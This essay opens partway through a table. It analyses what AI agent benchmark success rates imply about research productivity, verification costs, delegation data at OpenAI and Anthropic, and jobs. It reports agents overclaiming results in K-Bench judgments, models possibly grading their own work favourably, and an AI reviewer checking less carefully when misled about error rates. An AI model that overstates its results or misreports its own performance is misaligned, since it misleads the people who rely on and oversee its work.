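| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that this figure covers only the model's own time. Once an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the failures, GPT-5 makes the work about 12% faster, and GPT-4o makes it slower.

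If experts also kept the deliverables that lost but were still usable, they would keep roughly 80% of GPT-5's work, and the workflow would be about 2.1 times as fast. Even a perfect model could make it at most about 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. Exceeding that limit would require reviewing faster or not reviewing everything.

In the last column, the expert keeps requesting new attempts until one succeeds, which takes V/p hours on average if the model's own time is negligible. With a one-hour check, that is 2.8 hours at a 36% success rate and 6.4 hours at 15.7%. This assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. On tasks like the 171 in LifeSciBench that no model passed, the expert might never get a successful attempt.

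A professional who can predict which tasks the agent will do well can save more time by delegating only those. Suppose the 36% average comes from two equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 60% and 12%. Delegating everything takes 3.56 hours per task. Delegating only the easier kind takes 2.6 hours for those tasks and 4 hours for the rest, or 3.3 hours on average. The agent's overall pass rate is 36% either way, which is one reason to publish separate rates for different kinds of work.

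### When a failed answer is worth repairing

Professionals rarely throw away a whole report because of one wrong figure. If repairing a failed answer takes a fraction r of the time needed to do the task by hand, the expected time becomes

V + (1 − p)rH.

With r = 0.5, the expected time falls from 3.56 to 2.28 hours for the 36% agent and from 4.37 to 2.69 hours for the 15.7% agent, so the weaker agent now saves time instead of adding it. Even an agent that never passed would save an hour, since checking and repairing its work would take 3 hours, compared with 4 hours to do the task without it.

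Partial credit has economic value here because a failed answer that meets most of the criteria may need little work, which a pass rate doesn't reflect. But the partial-credit score doesn't measure r, because reports with the same score can need very different amounts of repair. If repairs took 25% longer than doing the task by hand, as they might when an agent has invented data throughout, using the 36% agent would take 4.2 hours per task.

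The possible time savings vary widely with how long professionals take to repair failed work, even when the other numbers are known. Lijo recalculated GPT-5's speedup on GDPval under assumptions ranging from repairs that take no time to a complete redo, and got values from 1.1 to 3.6. A benchmark could narrow this range by timing professionals as they repair a sample of failed deliverables.

### Errors that the checker misses

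The calculations so far assume that the professional catches every failure. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every good answer but misses a fifth of the bad ones. Out of 100 answers from the 36% agent, the checker accepts 36 good ones and about 13 of the 64 bad ones, so about 26% of the accepted answers are wrong. In general, if the checker misses a share m of the bad answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

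m(1 − p) / [p + m(1 − p)].

With the 15.7% agent, 52% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker is just as careful as with the 36% agent. If the professional correctly redoes every rejected answer, 13% of all the finished work is wrong with the 36% agent and 17% with the 15.7% agent.

Missed errors also make delegation look faster, because nobody spends time fixing them. The expected time with the 36% agent drops from 3.56 hours to 3.05. Lijo therefore argues for reporting time saved alongside the increase in undetected errors, and dividing the time saved by that increase to get a break-even time per error. Delegation saves 0.95 hours per task and adds 0.128 undetected errors, so it saves time overall only if an undetected error takes less than about 7.4 hours to deal with. If professionals get 5% of these tasks wrong without the agent, and 5% of the ones they redo, delegation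 adds fewer errors and the break-even time rises to 9.2 hours.

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time.

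If an agent replaces a professional, nobody checks the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a professional H hours by hand, checking the agent's version takes V hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the checker misses a fraction m of its failures. Let c be the harm from an undetected error, expressed in hours of professional time. The expected total of work and harm is H if a professional does the task by hand, V + (1 − m)(1 − p)H + m(1 − p)c if a professional checks the agent's work, and (1 − p)c if nobody checks. The table shows which option has the lowest total when H = 4, V = 1 and m = 0.2. These totals exclude the agent's running costs and assume that professionals make no mistakes in their own work.

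| Agent's success rate | Use the work unchecked | Have a professional check it | Do the task by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | c below 6 hours | 6 to 7.4 hours | above 7.4 hours |
| 70% | c below 8 hours | 8 to 34 hours | above 34 hours |
| 90% | c below 17 hours | 17 to 134 hours | above 134 hours |
| 99% | c below 129 hours | 129 to 1,484 hours | above 1,484 hours |

An agent can therefore replace a professional only if it has a high success rate or its errors do little harm. A firm that wants rough summaries of trade magazines might reasonably use an agent that fails a third of the time, since a bad summary matters little. Even a 99% success rate would be far too low for the packaging company's freight task, where one wrong figure could commit the client to about €4.5 billion.

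At a 36% success rate, checking is the best option for only a narrow range of errors, mainly because the professional redoes every rejected answer from scratch. If repairing an answer took half as long as redoing it, checking would be best for errors that waste between 4 and 15 hours. Faster repair makes assistance useful in many more cases, but it doesn't help when nobody checks the work.

### How well people check

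The assumption that a reviewer misses only a fifth of the bad answers may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Such an interface would reduce the time spent checking (V) but hardly change the share of bad answers missed (m).

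Expertise reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that a professional will be misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real system might err less often, which could make its errors harder to notice.

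Overstating an agent's success rate can also make checkers less careful. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the model missed no errors in 40 briefs. When they put the rate at 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. The prompt told the model what checks and errors cost, so this result is weak evidence of how people would respond. But AI reviewers are common in agent software, and an inflated benchmark score could mislead them in the same way.

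Employees may also have weaker reasons to check than their employers would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who must put in the effort of checking, while the institution suffers much of the harm from failure. In its main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so delegating without checking makes results worse. A worker who catches at least 38% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks can match the old success rate. But a small difference in checking ability can determine whether doing so is worth the worker's effort. Two similar employees with the same agent might therefore produce work of very different quality, even if both act rationally.

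Having a person check an AI's work doesn't always improve the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's opinion as independent of their own when both partly rest on the same information. In this model, beyond a certain level of capability, the AI alone makes better decisions than the person using it. This result is theoretical and covers only one kind of mistake.

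An employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs good evidence that the agent is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes. If the agent passed all 70 tasks in the consulting benchmark, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 4%. The evidence also has to come from checking the agent on the same kind of work the employer wants to stop checking.

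### When one weak step spoils the whole

An agent's average success rate can be treated as the share of a job it can do, but only if each of the job's tasks has value on its own. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies production in which a mistake in any step can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made its O-rings malfunction.

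In Kremer's model, output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qᵢ is the average share of the product's value that remains after step i. Ten steps at 95% each leave 60% of the value, and ten at 99% leave 90%. A four-point improvement in every step therefore raises output by half. If nine steps are perfect and one is at 20%, output is also 20%, although the average over the ten steps is 92%.

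Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef. Agents can partly overcome this limit by making many cheap attempts, but only where software or a person can pick out the best attempt.

Catching mistakes between steps also limits the damage. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure. If their work was acceptable, Rembrandt added the face and hands. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) ask where a firm should put such checks when AI can do some of the steps. If a chain of AI steps is checked only at the end, its probability of success is the product of the steps' individual probabilities, but the worker has to do only one check per attempt.

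This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If A, B and C are considered separately, A and B are quicker by hand and C is quicker with AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of time. But if AI does all three and the worker checks only the result of C, an attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, and repeating it until it succeeds takes 4/0.2565 = 15.6 units. A 26% success rate is enough here because checking is so much quicker than doing the whole job by hand, which takes 39 units.

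The example assumes that the checker catches every bad result. If the checker missed a fifth of them, about 37% of the accepted results would be wrong. The example also assumes that checking the end result takes no longer when AI has done the earlier steps, which is doubtful for research because a reader can't tell from a polished conclusion whether the agent cleaned the data properly.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues give a four-step workflow in which AI is reasonably good at two steps. The firm automates those two as a chain if they are next to each other, but if they are separated by steps that AI does badly, the cheapest plan uses no AI at all. A benchmark that tests each step separately would give the same scores in both cases.

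### Fewer workers without a complete replacement

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker spends two hours on each, and each comes out at half of its possible quality. Output is the product of the four qualities, 0.5⁴, or about 6% of the maximum. If a machine does two of the tasks as well as the worker did, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others. If that doubles their quality to 100%, output rises to 25%, and the worker becomes more valuable even though the machine does half the tasks.

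On this view, adding up the shares of tasks that AI can do overstates how many jobs it will displace. But the size of the gain depends on quality rising in proportion to the time spent on the remaining tasks. An analyst who already does those tasks well may have little use for the extra hours.

A firm may need fewer workers even if each one who remains becomes more valuable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a coauthor describe a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If a new tool lets each of them make ten, and customers still want ten a day, the firm needs only one worker, and nine people lose their jobs even though the tool can't do any of those jobs alone. If lower prices led customers to buy more than ten times as many calculators, the firm would hire instead. Jack Dorsey's company Block gave a similar reason for cutting its staff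 from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026).

The same arithmetic applies to research agents. If checking and repairing an agent's work takes 2.28 hours instead of 4, 57 analysts can do the current work of 100. Whether the other 43 lose their jobs depends on whether clients want more research when it costs less, which can't be inferred from the 36% success rate or even from a rate of 90%.

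Imas and the coauthor also argue that firms have more reason to automate a job's last remaining task, because doing so eliminates a whole salary, while automating one task out of twenty saves much less. A reader commenting on their article concluded that white-collar workers may become more valuable for years and then suddenly lose their jobs.

### Human direction hidden in the task

Most research jobs include deciding how to do the work, but benchmark tasks sometimes specify the method. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 60 projects in 11 scientific fields, each written in four versions with the same data, goals and scoring. It tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software in August 2026.

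| What the task statement includes | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Full method and procedure | 50.91 |
| General method only | 29.10 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 26.99 |

In one project, the agent gets measurements of a pattern that changes over time and has to predict its later state. The most detailed version of the task gives the equation that governs the pattern, a way to represent it numerically and the formulas for each time step. The next version identifies the equation only as fourth-order and suggests some suitable families of methods. In the third, the agent must work out both the equation and the method from the data. The last adds misleading suggestions, such as "try a simpler neural surrogate first?", along with chatter about sports and deadlines.

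Removing the detailed procedure caused about 90% of the drop in performance between full guidance and none, and removing the general method caused the other 10%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with turning a method into a working procedure, rather than with choosing one. But in the pattern project, full guidance also includes the equation, so the drop may partly reflect missing facts about the system.

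The amount of guidance also changes how the agents compare. When given the full method, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71.8. When given only the goal and data, Claude scored 40.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6. An employer who saw only the first pair of scores would have no reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol for less structured work, though Claude's scores come from a single run.

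In the delegation formula, V includes the time spent writing detailed guidance. If the ASI-Bench averages were success rates, full guidance would raise p by 24 percentage points and save just under an hour on a four-hour task (0.24 × 4). A professional who needed longer than that to write the guidance would lose time by providing it. This could happen with a research problem, where finding the right equation and numerical method may be most of the work.

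The ASI-Bench scores are partial credit, not pass rates, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how scientists would score on the four versions. Scientists would presumably also do worse if they weren't given a method. Even so, the results show that a high score on a fully specified task is much stronger evidence that an agent can carry out a plan than that it can replace the person who makes the plan.

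### Three ways to read the scores

Some researchers read imperfect success rates as evidence that agents can only assist professionals. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the best agent passed 68.3% of 82 tasks modeled on a research intern's work. The paper describes agents as unable to fully replace human researchers, partly because they overlook details that people find obvious. That is right for work where errors are serious, since even with a 90% success rate someone would have to check the results. But the paper's contributors designed the tasks around difficulties they had met when using agents, so the score is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle an intern's ordinary week. An agent with a low average score may also be reliable on some routine part of the work, and could take over that part completely.

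A low pass rate also doesn't show that agents are useful assistants. With a 15.7% pass rate, the agent in the four-hour example wastes time unless its failures are easy to repair, and nobody has measured whether they are.

Others reply that success rates are rising too fast for these limits to last. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. An agent with the later rate would be well past the break-even point in the four-hour example. For substitution, though, the failure rate matters more, and it fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. If it kept falling by the same proportion every 13 months, it would reach 5% in about five more years. At the faster pace since mid-2026, it would take less than three. Neither extrapolation is reliable, since the agents also got better software and more time during this period. But people planning a career in research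 would be unwise to assume that the current failure rate will last.

Adoption could also change more suddenly than benchmark scores. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a small improvement in AI often changes nothing, and then another makes a whole chain of steps worth automating at once. A profession could therefore change little for years while scores rise steadily, and then reorganize rapidly.

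A pass rate can't be converted directly into a number of jobs, because benchmarks leave out the consequences of errors, the work of defining a task and the demand for the finished product. But a measured success rate can still exclude some claims about replacing or assisting professionals, contrary to the most skeptical view that benchmarks have no bearing on either, because the time saved by delegating a task always depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose checking the agent's work takes a quarter as long as doing the task, and failures have to be redone from scratch. An agent that succeeds 15% of the time then can't save a professional any time on average on that kind of task, while one that succeeds 60% of the time can if the checker catches the failures.

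## What happens when agents do research work in practice

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks assigned by the companies' own researchers. The tasks come from the researchers' actual work, but the researchers choose which ones to delegate, so the success rates are harder to interpret than benchmark scores.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) breaks these rates down by how long each task would have taken a person.

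| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. According to *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model to answer users' requests. That 25% equals the break-even rate for a four-hour task that takes an hour to check.

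*InfraDev* (2026), published a month earlier, found the same weakness. It has 36 tasks in building AI infrastructure. Each of the six agents tested solved only one of the ten inference tasks, compared with between 26% and 53% of the training tasks. With so few inference tasks, one in ten is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 40%, so the result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 25%.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company estimated success for the months up to July. An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, since no person had done them.

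Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can raise or lower the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks and the classifier finds a clear outcome for 600. If 276 of those are successes, the published rate is 46%. The true rate would be 28% if the other 400 tasks all failed and 68% if they all succeeded. Classifier mistakes can also distort the rate. If the classifier counted a tenth of the failures as successes, a true rate of 40% would appear as 46%.

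The September report also shows that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If the two reports counted successes in the same way, agents finished 13% of these tasks alone in March, and more than 26% were finished with or without human help. The 13% is more relevant to whether agents can replace professionals, and the higher figure to whether they can assist them, although a success that needed six interventions may not have saved anyone time.

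### How the choice of tasks affects the rate

The mix of tasks OpenAI delegated to agents changed between March and October, so the higher success rates could reflect better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both. If researchers learn that agents are good at watching training runs and bad at inference code, they will have agents watch more training runs, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

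The two effects can be separated if the success rate for each kind of task is known. Let wⱼ be the share of delegated tasks that are of kind j, and pⱼ the agents' success rate on them. The overall rate is Σwⱼpⱼ, and its change from March to October is

Σ wⱼ(March) × [pⱼ(October) − pⱼ(March)] + Σ [wⱼ(October) − wⱼ(March)] × pⱼ(October).

The first sum is the improvement on March's mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the new mix. The invented example below has only two kinds of task and reproduces OpenAI's overall rates for two-to-four-hour tasks.

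| | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Coding | 80% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Overall | | 23% | | 46% |

In this example, better agents account for 9 of the 23 points (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5) and the new mix of tasks accounts for the other 14 (0.4 × 60 − 0.4 × 25). A change in the mix could just as easily lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would tend to have this effect. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

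Knowing what to delegate helps OpenAI because it saves researchers from checking attempts that were likely to fail. But the 46% doesn't measure the share of researchers' work that agents can do, because it leaves out tasks that nobody would trust to an agent. When benchmark designers discard tasks that agents can do easily, they skew the sample in the opposite direction, so a benchmark may understate success on ordinary work while delegation data overstate it.

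### Faulty work and the cost of finding it

In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost an outside customer $2,400. The Rundown AI adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, some of which was bad. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", plausible-looking output of little value. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.

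In October, OpenAI released AI-written mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them a day later, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day and made more corrections later in the month. Many of the results came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Most research has no such proofs, so a similar error could go unnoticed for much longer.

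Researchers often check AI-written code informally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly by people at American universities. Each described one task and how the researcher had judged the AI's work. More than half had run the code, but few had used automated tests or asked another person to review it. A program can run without crashing and still mistakenly drop a tenth of the patients from a dataset. Researchers' confidence in their checks was unrelated to how they had checked, and depended more on their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The survey predates current agents, which can write and run many tests themselves, but those tests help only if they check for the right mistakes.

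### Research speed at Anthropic

Delegation data cover single tasks, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined whether AI had sped up research across Anthropic as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

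The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which could exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who left out unreleased models and looked only at public ones could see one jump in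 capability and otherwise steady progress.

METR tentatively judges that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but the evidence for this is largely hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping rival developers. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge between them.

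The assessment also has no comparison group, so it can't show how the same research would have gone without AI. Its main measure of research progress is a set of benchmark scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but notes that it may not extend to more complex work. Progress was less clear in METR's tests of how well models design evaluations, which is another reason for caution. The assessment is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence about the cause.

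### How people can stay in charge of faster research

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up or stop. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. Agents could still speed up research a lot, because much of a researcher's time goes into carrying out decisions.

Suppose a project takes ten days. A researcher spends two days choosing the question and designing the experiment, five days writing code and running it, and three days interpreting the results. If agents cut the middle stage from five days to one, the project takes six days and research moves 1.67 times as fast, although the researcher makes every decision as before. In general, if agents make a share a of the work k times as fast, the speedup is

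1 / (1 − a + a/k).

With a = 0.5, the speedup cannot exceed 2, however fast the agents become. A researcher can partly get around this limit by running several projects at once, and at the peak of an average day, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running simultaneously. But each project still needs someone to judge its results. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

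Anthropic reports a similar division of work. In August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The 26% figure depends partly on Claude's ratings, so it could be biased in much the same way as any model's grade of its own work.

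Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of researchers' labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.
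2. Better algorithms require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling it through labor alone takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labor needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is a tenfold speedup.
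4. Anthropic's employees informally reported about a twelvefold speedup, which fits.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that Anthropic would probably have increased its computing power for experiments along with its labor. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labor alone would take about 7.4 times the labor (3^(1/0.55)), but if computing power for experiments also tripled, three times the labor would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but computing power used to test ideas is a separate input.

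Cotra's tenfold estimate also conflicts with the assumption that agents do the coding and people do everything else at their old speed. Under the speedup formula, a tenfold gain is possible only if agents help with at least 90% of the work. Either agents already speed up much of the reading, planning and interpretation too, or the true gain is smaller. The employees' reports don't show which is true, because nobody compared them with the time the same work would have taken without AI.

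### Requests from working scientists

AI research is unusually suitable for agents because software can test many of its ideas. *K-Bench* covers a wider range of science, using requests that people had sent to K-Dense's commercial research agent. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues at K-Dense ran the study in August 2026. They drew 200 sessions at random and kept the 178 that all nine tested models could complete. About two-thirds of the requests concern life sciences or health. Seventy percent came with files. In the shortest quarter of requests, the median length was 96 bytes, or about one sentence.

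Each model received only the user's first message and its attachments, and could search the web and run code. Three AI judges, who did not know which model did the work, read the record of each run and opened the files it produced. They graded eight aspects of the work and the work overall on the 0-to-10 scale, where 8 means acceptable.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.80 to 8.23, so it is unclear whether it reached 8. But two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8. Across all nine models, 47.6% of the grades were below 8. The judges mostly agreed on the models' ranking but not on how high the grades should be, so *K-Bench* is better evidence about which model is stronger than about how many scientists would accept the work.

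The faults resemble the complaints at OpenAI. Every model scored better on communication than on scientific accuracy (7.33 and 6.22 on average). The judges found overclaiming, the most common fault, in 31.4% of their assessments. This combination is awkward for a scientist who has to check the work, because clear writing can make a claim look better supported than it is. The models also produced no file in 47.9% of runs. Some questions need only a written answer, but someone who asked for a cleaned dataset would have nothing to use.

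Using real requests avoids the bias of designers looking for tasks that agents fail, but some selection remains. The requests came from people who had chosen to use an AI agent, and dropping sessions that any model refused or failed to complete removes some of the failures users would have noticed. K-Dense also sells a research agent with specialized tools and access to more than 200 databases. It tested the models without these, so its customers may get better results, and it has a commercial interest in showing that the models alone fall short.

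*K-Bench* has no human baseline, and it discards everything the user wrote after the first message. In a real session, a scientist could reply that the agent had used the wrong control group and get a corrected analysis. The grades therefore measure what agents produce from a single, often vague request. They don't show whether the users finished their research sooner or had to fix the results.

### What has happened to jobs

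If agents were already replacing professionals on a large scale, employment figures might show it. Studies so far have found little sign of this, but they disagree about whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work.

In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), hiring of young Canadians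 had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result matters because a general slowdown in hiring usually affects beginners first. If youth hiring falls by 12% in exposed jobs and 10% in other jobs, AI could plausibly explain only the 2-point difference, and perhaps not even that if exposed industries were already shrinking. The American and French results do show a difference between more and less exposed jobs, which a general slowdown can't easily explain. But firms may have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do more of the work later, in which case employment could fall before agents are good enough to replace anyone.

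These studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, not by how often an agent passes a representative sample of an occupation's tasks, so none of them tests what a benchmark score implies about jobs. An occupation can be highly exposed because AI helps its workers or because AI could replace them.

The evidence from inside the AI companies doesn't fill this gap. In an OpenAI survey of 101 respondents, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. That suggests they find agents very valuable, but the question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show whether the remaining 60% could have done the team's work.

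### How to test a benchmark's prediction

A proper test would randomly sample recent requests, including routine ones, from each of, say, 40 organizations that produce market research, laboratory analyses or policy reports. Both agents and employees would complete the requests, and experts would grade the deliverables without knowing who had produced them. Researchers would also time employees as they checked and repaired the agents' work, and plant errors to see how many went unnoticed. They would then publish a prediction for each organization, for example that four-hour tasks will take 2.28 hours with an agent, with 5% more undetected errors.

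Over the following months, the researchers would randomly assign half of new requests to employees who may use the agent and the rest to employees who may not. Random assignment prevents people from delegating only the easy work, which is the main difficulty with OpenAI's figures. The researchers would record all the time spent on each request, including instructions, checks and corrections, and have experts grade the finished work blind. If tasks took 3.5 hours instead of the predicted 2.28, the researchers could tell from the records whether the agent had failed more often than expected or employees had needed longer to repair its work.

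Such an experiment could be a manageable size. If the time per task has a standard deviation of 3 hours, an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of one hour would require about 140 tasks per group, and detecting a saving of half an hour would require about 560 per group. Measuring rare but serious errors would take many more tasks, so researchers would need to pool results across organizations and keep looking for errors after clients had used the work.

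To test predictions about jobs, the researchers would have to assign access to the agent by organization rather than by request. Half of the organizations would get the agent a year before the others, and the researchers would compare hiring, departures and the amount of work each organization sold. If benchmark scores help predict employment, the changes should be largest where the predicted savings were largest, after allowing for demand. This comparison would still miss people who lose work because a competitor elsewhere uses agents, which only studies of a whole industry could detect.
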